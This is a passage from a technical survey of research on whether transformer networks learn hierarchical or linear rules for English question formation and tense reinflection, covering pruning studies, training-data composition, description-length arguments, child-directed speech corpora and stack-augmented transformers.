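Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the smallest subnetwork that matched the full network's accuracy to within 3 points. For the difficult pairs, its size rose sharply as the network began to generalize. If simplicity is measured by the number of components, the better solution was more complex. We can't tell from this result which rule is simpler for question formation, because BERT had already learned from large amounts of text and the task was different, but the same method might be used to measure that.

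### Predicting the rule from attention

Pruning on generalization examples requires knowing in advance on which new sentences the rules will give different answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention on ordinary, ambiguous examples reveals which rule a network will follow.

The main task was to classify strings of brackets. The hierarchical rule accepts only properly nested strings, such as "(())". The linear rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, while the test strings, such as "())(", satisfied only the linear rule. The researchers trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the weight decay and the random seed.

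A string is badly nested if at any point it has had more closing brackets than opening ones. In some networks, a head's attention from the end of the string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the badly nested test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head.

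Depth, number of heads and weight decay together predicted the rule even better, as long as the predictor had been fitted to networks with the same settings. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings alone did no better than chance, while the hierarchical heads still helped predict the rule.

To test whether the heads cause the behavior, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with one kind of hierarchical head became less hierarchical, as expected. Networks with another kind became more hierarchical, so the attention patterns of those heads had been reducing hierarchical behavior even though their presence predicted it. Wen and colleagues had already shown that a two-layer transformer can process nested brackets perfectly with uniform attention. Networks that follow a rule may therefore have an attention pattern that doesn't implement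 it, or may lack the pattern altogether.

For question formation, Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer networks that differed essentially only in their seeds. They looked in the first three layers for a head that, just before the question begins, puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ambiguous examples. Fifty-nine networks had one. The published precision and recall imply the following counts, with a network classed as hierarchical if its average probability for the main auxiliary was above 50%:

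| Main-auxiliary head | Hierarchical | Not hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 45 | 14 |
| Absent | 8 | 12 |

Of the networks with the head, 76% were hierarchical, compared with 40% of those without it. That is a real difference, but knowing whether a network has the head only slightly improves predictions of whether it is hierarchical. Predictions based on the head are right for 57 of the 79 networks, while guessing that every network is hierarchical would be right for 53.

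In every ambiguous question, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary. A head that attends to "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" is therefore doing what the linear rule requires, so its attention on these examples isn't specifically hierarchical. Switching off these heads changed the average score on the generalization set by less than one percentage point. The heads are correlated with the hierarchical rule, but that correlation gives little insight into how the network carries out the rule.

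The bracket experiments are more useful for explaining why a losing mechanism survives. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified the test strings by their first bracket alone. That rule fails on half of the unacceptable training strings, yet the networks scored at least 99% in distribution, so they must have used something else there. None of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay did this. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it. One could test whether weight decay also removes the linear subnetwork for questions.

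However, weight decay didn't consistently favor either of the two main rules. It made two-layer networks more hierarchical, but pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting. If weight decay favors simple solutions, then depth must affect which solution is simple.

### Separate components in large language models

In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) looked for a similar division in six pretrained models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They gave each model ten labeled sentences and then had it classify a new sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. The hierarchical grammars were ordinary English, Italian and Japanese. Most of the linear grammars used rules based on position, such as making "doesn't" the fifth word, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" counts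 as grammatical.

For each grammar, the researchers estimated how much every neuron contributed to the right judgment and kept the top 1%. Two hierarchical grammars shared more of these neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did. Switching off the neurons for hierarchical grammars also reduced accuracy on those grammars more than switching off the neurons for linear grammars did.

On linear grammars, however, the effects of the two sets of neurons didn't differ significantly in any of the three languages. The neurons for different linear grammars also had little in common. The evidence therefore supports the idea that hierarchical grammars share components, but not that linear grammars rely on a single opposing mechanism.

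Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the tests with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", to check that the neurons weren't just responding to familiar English. Switching off the English hierarchical neurons again impaired hierarchical judgments more than switching off the linear ones. But the researchers had made every ungrammatical hierarchical sentence by swapping its last two words, which in English produces endings like "chapter a". The invented sentences keep their real articles, so some of the shared neurons may only detect whether a sentence ends in an article, which is enough to identify the ungrammatical ones.

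These linear grammars also differ from the linear rule for questions. A model has to work out an unfamiliar rule from ten examples, whereas a network trained on ambiguous questions has seen only data that fit both rules. Separate components for the two kinds of grammar don't show that a large model retains the linear rule for questions, or that simplicity caused the separation.

### Testing simplicity inside a network

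*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows by construction that transformers can contain circuits for phrase-structure grammars, but leaves open whether training produces them. A causal test of the simplicity explanation would have to find the mechanisms that training produces, measure their complexity, and then change it.

Pruning is a good starting point because at step 9,000 both subnetworks exist while the full network still follows the linear rule. Researchers could compare the subnetworks' simplicity at that step, using a measure chosen beforehand, such as the number of heads or the weight norm needed for equal confidence. If simplicity drives the later shift, the hierarchical subnetwork should be simpler than the linear one in seeds that later shift, but not in seeds that stay linear. The measure would also have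 to include the layers' other weights, which the gates don't affect.

Even a correct prediction could reflect some other difference between seeds. The next step would be to continue training from step 9,000 with an extra penalty on the weights of heads that only the hierarchical subnetwork uses. This raises the penalty for using the hierarchical rule without changing the data or the prediction objective, so the shift should come later or not at all. Penalizing the heads that only the linear subnetwork uses should make the shift come earlier. An equal penalty on randomly chosen heads would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

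The same measurements could test whether grammar scores are related to the complexity of these mechanisms. If they are, the hierarchical subnetwork should be missing or more complex than the linear one on the 12 sentence types of simple agreement, where the hierarchical grammar wasn't the best description. If the hierarchical subnetwork were present and simpler, but the network still didn't follow the hierarchical rule, something other than simplicity would be determining which rule it follows.

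## 2024 to 2025: the composition of the training data decides the rule

Transformers with the same architecture, objective and training time can learn either the hierarchical or the linear rule, depending on which sentences they are trained to copy. Qin and colleagues showed this by keeping the 50,000 ambiguous questions from the standard data and changing only the 50,000 identity pairs, in which the output repeats the input. They trained six-layer language models for 300,000 steps, with the same 50 seeds for each data set.

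Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded sentences, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The other copies were right-branching, such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", where the clause comes at the end. They argue that in a right-branching sentence, a network can predict the auxiliary from the word just before it. In a center-embedded sentence, clauses of different lengths separate the subject from its auxiliary, and the network has to track a separate subject for each verb. They argue that a tree does this more efficiently than a record of which words tend to be neighbors. They overstate the contrast a little, because the question data also include sentences like "my walrus by the yaks does read", where a short phrase separates the subject from its auxiliary.

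| Statements the network copies | Result on the generalization set |
|---|---|
| None | No seed learns the hierarchical rule |
| Right-branching only | No seed learns the hierarchical rule; accuracy is about 25% |
| 99% right-branching, 1% center-embedded | 0% in every run |
| 1% right-branching, 99% center-embedded | Median accuracy far lower than without the 1% |
| Center-embedded only | Most seeds learn the hierarchical rule |

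All of these networks scored 100% in distribution.

A network guessing among the four auxiliaries would get 25% accuracy. The networks that copied only right-branching sentences therefore hadn't learned the linear rule either. They hadn't been trained on any center-embedded sentences and couldn't handle them, which is the problem McCoy and colleagues had added the copies to avoid. The mixture with 1% center-embedded copies is better evidence that the data affect the choice of rule. Those networks were trained on about 500 center-embedded sentences, enough to handle them consistently, and they followed the linear rule.

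### Tense needs no copies

Ahuja and colleagues had already tried removing all the identity pairs. This greatly reduced language models' accuracy on the generalization set for question formation but made little difference for tense reinflection. They suspect that removing the pairs makes the test sentences more unfamiliar in question formation. Without the pairs, the training data for questions contain no relative clauses on the subject, while the data for tense still contain every kind of sentence structure, so only the combinations of singular and plural nouns are new in the test.

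The tense result is also surprising because it can't be explained by agreement evidence, from which language models seemed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. In the tense pairs, all the nouns in a sentence have the same number, and past-tense verbs don't show agreement. Without the copies, nothing in the data distinguishes agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun, yet the networks still made verbs agree with the subject.

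Qin and colleagues also found the copies unnecessary for tense, so they dropped them and varied the tense pairs instead. They raised the share of center-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% with the total number of pairs fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored around chance on center-embedded test sentences and below chance on right-branching ones, which points to the linear rule. As the share rose toward 50%, most seeds came to succeed on both types. The preference for the hierarchical rule was strongest when nearly all the training sentences were center-embedded.

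These scores may not reflect the hierarchical rule, however, because a network that makes the verb agree with the first noun would get the same scores. A further experiment by Qin and colleagues makes this shortcut more plausible. They compared training on sentences like "the keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", where "keys" is the subject of both verbs, with training on sentences like "the keys that the bear uses are on the table", where each verb has its own subject. Accuracy was higher when more of the training sentences had one subject for both verbs, and in those sentences the first-noun shortcut works for both verbs. If networks learn the hierarchical rule by keeping track of several subjects at once, the sentences with two subjects should have taught it better. On question formation, both kinds of sentence worked equally well.

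### Measuring instability

Many runs never settled on a rule. Their training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed flat while their accuracy on the generalization set swung up and down, sometimes until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured these swings with total variation, the average change in accuracy from one saved copy of the network to the next:

$$TV=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|Acc_t-Acc_{t-1}\right|$$

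Here $Acc_t$ is accuracy on the generalization set at checkpoint *t*, and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints, which were 2,000 steps apart. Two invented runs, each with five changes, show how it works:

| Run | Accuracy at successive checkpoints | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles | 0, 20, 60, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Keeps switching | 0, 80, 20, 90, 30, 100 | 340 | 68 |

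Both runs start at 0% and end at 100%, so their final scores would not show the difference. The measure stays low when a run shifts only once from one rule to the other. Over 150 checkpoints, a climb from 0% to 100% with no reversals adds up to 100 points, or about 0.7 per checkpoint, whether it is sudden or slow.

Qin and colleagues compared total variation with final accuracy for five mixtures of right-branching and center-embedded copies. In every mixture, only runs that ended near 0% or 100% accuracy were stable. Mixtures dominated by one kind of sentence produced more stable runs than balanced ones. The researchers conclude that training becomes stable when a network consistently follows one rule.

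Part of this pattern could arise because accuracy changes only when the network's answers change. Suppose a network contains mechanisms for both rules, as Ahuja and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest, and the stronger mechanism for each sentence determines the answer. If the linear mechanism is far stronger, small changes in the weights won't alter any answers, and accuracy will stay at 0%. If the two are almost equal, the same changes will alter many answers. Runs at the extremes would then look more stable even if their weights were changing just as much. A run could still, in principle, stay at 50% by following each rule on a fixed half of the sentences, but none did with these data.

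### How many kinds of sentence

The variety of sentences matters, as does the share that are center-embedded. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees among the copies. Two sentences have the same tree if they differ only in their words, as "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" do. They then trained networks on 50,000 center-embedded copies built from different numbers of trees.

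| Distinct trees | Training | What the networks do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | Follow no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable | Vary from seed to seed and over time |
| 50 or more | Stable | Follow the hierarchical rule |

Qin and colleagues tested networks whose copies all had the same center-embedded tree. When asked to turn a statement with that tree into a question, the networks fronted the main auxiliary, although they had only ever copied such statements. The networks also did this for similar trees, but their accuracy fell to about 25% on very different ones. Qin and colleagues call the behavior with very few trees memorization, but copying one kind of sentence was enough to teach the networks how to form questions from that kind. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a sentence was to the copies.

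The researchers repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching copies, varying only the trees of the remaining 1%. They found the same progression from memorization through instability to a stable rule, but this time the rule was linear. Variety therefore makes a network more likely to adopt some general rule, while the share of center-embedded sentences affects which one.

### Delay and differences between seeds

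Qin and colleagues object that Ahuja and colleagues' grammar scores don't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule only after the linear one, or why some seeds never learn it. A grammar's score depends on the grammar and the data, and neither changes during training or differs between seeds. Ahuja and colleagues themselves say that the delay remains unexplained.

One could extend the explanation to cover changes during training by treating each training step as further evidence, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for their urn experiments. A learner would then start with the simpler rule and move to a more complex one once its better fit outweighed its added complexity. But this makes the hierarchical rule the more complex one, the reverse of what Ahuja and colleagues propose. It also requires the hierarchical rule to predict the training data better, and Murty and colleagues found no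 visible improvement in training loss during the shift to that rule.

Qin and colleagues propose instead that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the training data. Right-branching sentences favor the linear rule and center-embedded ones favor the hierarchical rule. They say this competition makes training unstable, so a network can still switch to the hierarchical rule late in training, and that a network trained without the competition learns one of the rules immediately.

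This explains the swings better than the grammar scores do. It also fits the pruning results, in which mechanisms for both rules survived to the end of training. But it doesn't explain why runs learn the linear rule first. On the original question data, every run fell to 0% on the generalization set at about the time the training loss leveled off, and some climbed only after that. If the two kinds of sentence were simply competing, some seeds should have started with the hierarchical rule. Something must make the linear rule quicker to learn. An obvious candidate is a bias toward simple functions early in training, like the one Chen and colleagues describe.

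Removing the competing copies doesn't remove the differences between seeds either. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds on each of several mixtures for 600,000 steps, twice the usual length. The scores formed two clusters, one at 0% and one between 80% and 100%, when only 10% of the copies were center-embedded. There were still two clusters when 90% or even 100% of the copies were center-embedded. Defenders of the competition account could answer that competition remains even at 100%, because all 50,000 questions are formed from right-branching statements. But then none of these data sets can test the claim that networks learn a rule immediately when there is no competition.

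### Is dependence on data a problem for simplicity?

A defender of the simplicity explanation can reasonably reply to these experiments that the shortest description of a data set depends on what is in it, so changing the sentences should change the rule. Qin and colleagues themselves argue that a tree keeps track of subjects and verbs more efficiently in center-embedded sentences, which is close to an argument about description length.

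The results on variety support this reply. When there are only a few kinds of sentence, a list of them is shorter than a general grammar, but with enough kinds the grammar becomes shorter. Qin and colleagues' unstable range also roughly agrees with Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on simple agreement, where networks trained on 12 sentence types favored neither rule and networks trained on 120 followed the hierarchical one. Twelve falls within the unstable range and 120 is well above it, although the two studies used different tasks and counted types differently.

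The mixtures are harder to explain because they contain roughly the same kinds of sentence in different proportions, and the published grammar scores count each kind only once. Those scores would be about the same whether 1% or 99% of the copies were center-embedded, yet at 1% every network followed the linear rule. A description-length account therefore has to include how often each kind of sentence occurs.

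Marty and colleagues give a formula that does this. An ideal learner with *N* training examples chooses the model *p* that minimizes

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the model needs compared with perfect predictions. They tested the formula on images of colored digits, not on language, but it is easy to apply to the copies.

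Suppose that the hierarchical description takes *K* more bits to write than the linear one but saves *s* bits on each center-embedded copy. If a share *c* of the 50,000 copies is center-embedded, the hierarchical description is shorter when

$$50{,}000\,c\,s>K$$

At 1%, the saving is 500*s* and the networks follow the linear rule, so *K* should be larger than 500*s*. At 10%, the saving is 5,000*s* and the networks follow the hierarchical rule in many of Zhao and colleagues' seeds, so *K* should be smaller than 5,000*s*. The switch between rules should therefore fall between 1% and 10%, and the formula accounts for it well.

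But Qin and colleagues also found a sharp drop in median accuracy at the opposite end, when they replaced just 1% of the center-embedded copies with right-branching ones. This change reduces the saving only from 50,000*s* to 49,500*s*, which is still nearly ten times as large as *K* can be, so the hierarchical description should still be strongly favored. The new copies also add little new information, since all 50,000 questions already begin with a right-branching statement.

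The median may exaggerate the drop. When scores cluster at 0% and 100%, the median depends on which cluster has more seeds. If 28 of 50 seeds score 100% and the rest score 0%, the median is 100%. If six of the successful seeds fail instead, the median is 0%, although the average has fallen only from 56% to 44%. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters both with and without right-branching copies, which suggests that something similar may have happened here. The 1% result would then reflect a modest change in the odds that a seed succeeds, and would be much weaker evidence against the simplicity explanation.

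That makes the differences between seeds the more serious problem. If each seed picks a rule at random, with a probability equal to the rule's posterior, a 70 to 30 split means that the two log scores differ by only ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The hand-written grammars for 120 types of simple agreement differed by 229, which would leave practically no seeds following the linear rule. The formula also implies that going from 10% to 100% center-embedded copies increases the saving tenfold. Unless *s* is tiny, the scores can't stay nearly tied across that range, but Zhao and colleagues found two clusters at both 10% and 100%.

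So description length can explain why different data sets favor different rules, but not why networks trained on the same data set learn different rules. Zhao and colleagues also found that depth affects this variation. At 90% center-embedded copies, three-layer networks' scores formed a single cluster around 70%, while six-layer networks' scores split between 0% and 100%.

### Speech to children

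All of these data sets are artificial. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and LSTMs on 8.5 million words of real speech to children, using ten seeds for each design. This is near the lower end of the estimated 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by age three, so Yedetore and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a learner like a child to favor the hierarchical rule after this much speech. The networks predicted new speech better than a statistical model based on five-word sequences.

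The researchers then tested the networks on questions. From a statement like "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they made six questions by putting a copy of the first or the main auxiliary at the front, then deleting one or neither of the two original auxiliaries. They recorded which question each network assigned the highest probability.

| Question | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?" (linear rule) | 1% | 1% |
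| "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" | 39% | 31% |
| "Has the dog who has seen a boy did try?" | 20% | 25% |
| "Did the dog who seen a boy did try?" | 14% | 16% |
| "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" (hierarchical rule) | 12% | 6% |
| "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" | 14% | 21% |

The networks rarely chose the correct question, but they almost never chose the one the linear rule produces either. The question they chose most often differs from the correct one only in its first word. Its only error is the mismatch between "has" and "try", which are eight words apart. This looks more like a failure to connect distant words than a preference for moving the first auxiliary.

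In another experiment, they trained the networks on 10,870 real pairs of statements and questions. The networks chose the right first word for nearly 100% of new questions from the same source. On sentences where the rules disagree, the networks followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, but the result depended heavily on which auxiliaries the sentence contained. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually began the question with the same one, regardless of its position in the statement. Training first on all the speech helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse.

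This seems to conflict with Perfors and colleagues' finding that a context-free grammar gives the best description of speech to a child. But their learner received word categories instead of words, and a regular grammar scored higher when they counted every occurrence of a sentence, as a network's training loss does. On that measure, a simplicity account would predict the linear outcome.

The 120-type experiment is harder to explain in the same way, because counting every sentence there would favor memorization. Discounting repetition, as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does, could solve this. If *k* occurrences of a type count as only $k^a$, the context-free grammar keeps its lead over the regular one on the 120 types as long as *a* is below about 0.4, but loses it on the speech to children once *a* is above about 0.1. One measure of simplicity could therefore fit both results if *a* is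 between these values. This calculation is rough because it treats all sentence types in the speech as equally common.

Longer training might also reconcile the two findings. Yedetore and colleagues chose their networks' settings by how well the networks predicted new speech, and Murty and colleagues had shown that this kind of accuracy can level off long before the hierarchical rule appears. However, longer training is riskier on real speech, because a transformer with 43 million weights can start to memorize 8.5 million words and get worse at predicting new sentences.

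A larger corpus alone doesn't seem to be enough for transformers to learn the hierarchical rule. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of speech, subtitles, stories and simple written English. They tested whether the networks preferred questions like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" to "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Accuracy was between 52% and 56% at every corpus size, where chance is 50%, and was lowest with 100 million words. Removing the few training sentences that directly support the hierarchical rule made almost no difference. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%. Yang and colleagues stopped training early, so their results don't rule out a shift to the hierarchical rule later in training.

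The kind of text may matter more. Sentences in the speech to children average five words, which leaves little room for center embedding, while those in Wikipedia average 25. Yang and colleagues' transformers scored between 59% and 61% on questions after training on Wikipedia, higher than after training on the child-oriented text at every size. However, the paper's overall statistical analysis favors the child-oriented text.

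Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested the effect of sentence structure more directly. They prepared two 50-million-token sets of English Wikipedia text. One had no sentences with a noun between subject and verb or with deeply embedded clauses, while in the other such sentences made up half the training mixture. After further training on text without such sentences, networks that had started with the second set scored 61% on subject-verb agreement, and the others scored 56%. The effect is real but small, and it may not be due to center embedding, because the second set also contained direct examples of verbs agreeing with a distant subject.

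They also gave the words new token numbers before the second round of training, so the network had to relearn the same English vocabulary. The benefit of the richer text then disappeared. A network that had learned a grammar independent of particular words should have been able to reuse it. The simplicity explanation for questions depends on this kind of reuse, although in that case the statements and questions share their words.

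Pretraining on speech to children can still prepare a network to learn the hierarchical rule, as it did for Mueller and Linzen's model. That model differed in design and objective from Yedetore and colleagues' networks, but its later training also used artificial questions instead of real ones. The standard artificial data include thousands of copied center-embedded sentences, while Yedetore and colleagues' 10,870 pairs contained only questions that adults had asked. Training Yedetore and colleagues' networks on the artificial data after the speech to children would show how much of the difference in results comes from those copies.

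## 2025 to 2026: what counts as simple depends on the network

Changing the training sentences also changes which grammar describes them most briefly, so experiments that vary the data can't easily separate the two explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the network instead, because a simplicity score that depends only on the sentences stays the same. DuSell and Cotterell gave small transformers a stack, the last-in-first-out memory that parsers use to track unfinished phrases. They kept the language modeling objective, so the networks still learned to predict the statement as well as the question.

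### A stack that training can adjust

This idealized trace shows how a stack could identify the main auxiliary in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

| Word | Action | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| my | no-op | empty |
| walrus | push the subject | subject |
| who | push the clause | subject, clause |
| doesn't | no-op | subject, clause |
| sing | pop the clause | subject |
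| does | no-op | subject |
| move | pop the subject | empty |

A push adds an item to the stack, a pop removes the top one, and a no-op changes nothing. When the network reads "doesn't", the relative clause is on top, so the auxiliary belongs to that clause. By the time it reads "does", the subject is on top, as it would be in "My walrus does move". The network can therefore treat an unfamiliar kind of sentence like a familiar one. The correct parse tree helped McCoy and colleagues' tree network in the same way.

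In an ordinary stack, each action either happens or doesn't, so gradient descent can't adjust it by small amounts. A differentiable stack performs all the actions at once, each in proportion to a weight. The simpler of the two designs that DuSell and Cotterell tested, the superposition stack, stores vectors. At every word, the network outputs probabilities for push, no-op and pop, and the new stack is the average of the three resulting stacks, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose *u* is on top of *v*, and the network assigns probability 0.7 to pushing *x*, 0.2 to doing nothing and 0.1 to popping. The new top is then 0.7*x* + 0.2*u* + 0.1*v*. A small change in the probabilities changes the top slightly, so the network can learn when to push and pop without anyone labeling the phrases.

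The nondeterministic stack handles ambiguity better. After "sing", the relative clause might be over, or an object such as "songs" might follow. One history of actions pops the clause, and another keeps it on the stack. In a superposition stack, the next word's action probabilities are the same for every history. In a nondeterministic stack, they depend on what is on top in each history, and they don't have to add up to one. If "does" has a weight of 9 in the history with the subject on top and a weight of 1 in the other, two histories that were equally likely now have shares of 90% and 10%. In simplified form, the network then reads

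$$r_t=\frac{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)\,v(\pi)}{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)}$$

Here *π* ranges over all possible histories, *ψ(π)* is the product of the action weights in *π*, and *v(π)* is the vector on top of the stack at the end of *π*.

### The right first word in the wrong question

DuSell and Cotterell used transformers with five layers and about 200,000 weights. In the stack versions, a stack replaced ordinary attention in one or two layers. They trained five networks of each design until the loss on new ambiguous examples stopped improving. They also tried recurrent networks with and without stacks, but these mostly failed even on ambiguous examples, because they couldn't copy the input reliably.

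The transformers all scored above 99% on ambiguous English questions. The table shows their averages on the generalization set.

| Transformer | Hierarchical first word | Whole hierarchical question | Whole linear question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
| One superposition stack | 33% | 4% | 20% |
| Two superposition stacks | 70% | 16% | 22% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 73% | **32%** | 2% |
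| Two nondeterministic stacks | **86%** | 19% | 7% |

The first words of the plain transformer's questions fit the hierarchical rule better than the linear one, but its whole questions fit the linear rule better. The results can differ because the network has to put an auxiliary at the front and then leave the same auxiliary out of its old position, and first-word accuracy tests only the first step.

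The plain transformer produced the correct question less than 1% of the time when it started with the main auxiliary, but completed the linear question about a third of the time when it started with the first auxiliary. It may have made errors like "Does my walrus who sing does move?", which fronts the main auxiliary but deletes the other one. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks often made this mistake in 2018, though DuSell and Cotterell don't report how often their transformers did.

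This is a problem for most of the evidence on question formation, because the studies of long training, objectives and data composition all relied on first-word accuracy. Their networks were larger and trained for longer, so they may have learned the whole hierarchical rule, but perfect first-word accuracy doesn't establish that.

Whole-question accuracy has the opposite weakness, because unrelated errors also lower it. On German questions, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack fronted the right verb 100% of the time but produced the whole question only 0.4% of the time. It almost never produced the linear question either, so a preference for the linear rule can't explain the failure. Scoring whole outputs under both rules, as DuSell and Cotterell do, helps distinguish a network that follows the wrong rule from one that makes other mistakes.

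Their percentages also aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because they measure the probability a network assigns to an answer, while earlier studies checked only its top choice. A network that always assigned the main auxiliary a probability of 60% would score 60% here and 100% in the earlier studies.

The nondeterministic stack has a large effect on whole questions. The five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, but the plain transformer's average was close to zero. The difference in first-word accuracy, 73% against 65%, could easily be chance. About two thirds of the time, even the network with one nondeterministic stack produced a question that fits neither rule.

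The stack didn't make the transformer generally prefer the hierarchical rule. On a version of tense reinflection that uses "do" and "does", the plain transformer produced the whole hierarchical sentence 15% of the time and the linear one 85% of the time. With one nondeterministic stack, the figures were 42% and 52%, so the linear rule was still more common. On McCoy and colleagues' original tense data, the stack made no useful difference, with 6% for the hierarchical rule and 94% for the linear one. Longer training might have changed this, since Murty and colleagues' networks shifted toward the hierarchical rule on the original tense task only after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off.

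DuSell and Cotterell also found that adding weight decay generally made networks less hierarchical. An efficiency account of the late shift requires that the hierarchical rule need smaller weights than the linear one. If it did, weight decay should have made networks more hierarchical.

### Does architecture compete with simplicity?

DuSell and Cotterell remark that simplicity is relative to the learner's parameterization, which suggests that architecture and simplicity are compatible explanations. A plain transformer has to build something like a stack out of attention heads, while a stack transformer only has to learn when to push and pop. The hierarchical rule may therefore have a shorter description in the stack transformer's terms. On this view, the architecture sets the description language, and the data determine which rule is shortest in that language.

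Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, make this idea precise for networks that see only part of their input. Let *Π(x)* be the part of the input *x* that the network can see, and let *ℓ(g)* be the length of a rule *g* that uses only that part. The length of a rule *f* on the whole input then becomes

$$\ell^{\Pi}(f)=\min_{g:\,f=g\circ\Pi}\ell(g)$$

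If *f* depends on anything outside the visible part, no such *g* exists and the length is infinite. Restricting the visible part can therefore eliminate a shortcut that would otherwise be the shortest rule.

They tested this on nested arithmetic, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), using two versions of the same six-layer transformer. One read the full record of the calculation so far. The other started a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations two to two and a half times the training limit, the version with fresh contexts got 98.6% right, while the version with the full record got 10.6%.

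The same reasoning applies to agreement. If a network had access only to the subject when choosing a verb, "agree with the available noun" would be a short rule, and the network couldn't express agreement with the most recent noun when that noun wasn't the subject. DuSell and Cotterell's stack adds a memory, but the remaining attention layers can still attend to every earlier word, so the network can still express the linear rule. That could be why the stack helped with questions but didn't reverse the preference on tense.

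The result doesn't fit easily with the argument that predicting statements makes a network learn phrases it can then reuse for questions. In that argument, representing phrases adds the same complexity whichever question rule the network follows, because it needs phrases for the statements anyway. A stack that only made phrases simpler to represent should then make no difference. Either the stack also shortens the question rule, or the plain transformer wasn't using phrases to predict the statements.

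Changing a network's architecture can change what it learns easily, even if the change adds nothing that resembles a parser. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, researchers replaced a transformer's fixed non-linear functions with ones they had tuned for a particular task. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times faster. On some tasks, large differences between seeds also disappeared, which suggests that results may vary between seeds when an architecture suits a task poorly. The gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the tuned networks did worse on those tasks than a standard transformer. No one has tuned an architecture in this way for question formation.

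The claim that the architecture determines what is simple can also be made to fit any result. If the stack transformer had preferred the linear rule, researchers could have said that the stack made that rule simpler. To avoid this, they need a way to measure simplicity for a given network without looking at its answers on the generalization set. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists many definitions of simplicity, including low frequency, few parameters and a decision boundary with few straight pieces, and expects most of them to agree in practice. They don't always agree, and some don't distinguish the hierarchical rule from the linear one.

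### Counting random networks

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured how often randomly chosen weights produce each function. If *P(f)* is the fraction of random networks that compute a function *f*, then −log₂ *P(f)* works as a description length in bits. For example, if one random network in 1,024 computes a function, its description length is 10 bits.

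They used a small network with seven on-off inputs and one on-off output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If all were equally likely, a sample of ten billion random networks would almost certainly contain no function twice. Instead, the share of the *r*th most common function closely followed

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}$$

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of random networks, and the functions' shares span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were also simple in other ways, since they compressed well and short logical expressions could describe them. This bias toward simple functions exists before any training.

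To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any weight setting that fits the data. The odds of ending with the hierarchical rule would then be its share of random networks divided by the linear rule's share. If the two shares are similar, this could explain why different seeds lead to different rules, since each seed is in effect a random draw.

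The assumption that training draws at random from the settings that fit the data also does not explain why networks start with the linear rule and switch to the hierarchical rule thousands of steps later.

No one has measured what share of a transformer's possible weight settings implements each rule. Counting how many random networks follow each rule wouldn't work, because random weights almost never produce a well-formed question. Counting trained networks instead would measure the preference that researchers want to explain.

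### Sensitivity to one change

Sensitivity is easier to measure. For a function *f* of *n* on-off inputs, the sensitivity at a particular input is the number of single changes that alter the output:

$$s(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is *x* with its *i*th value flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean sensitivity over all inputs. It is 0 for a constant function and reaches its maximum, *n*, for the parity function. Parity indicates whether the number of ones is even, so every flip changes the answer.

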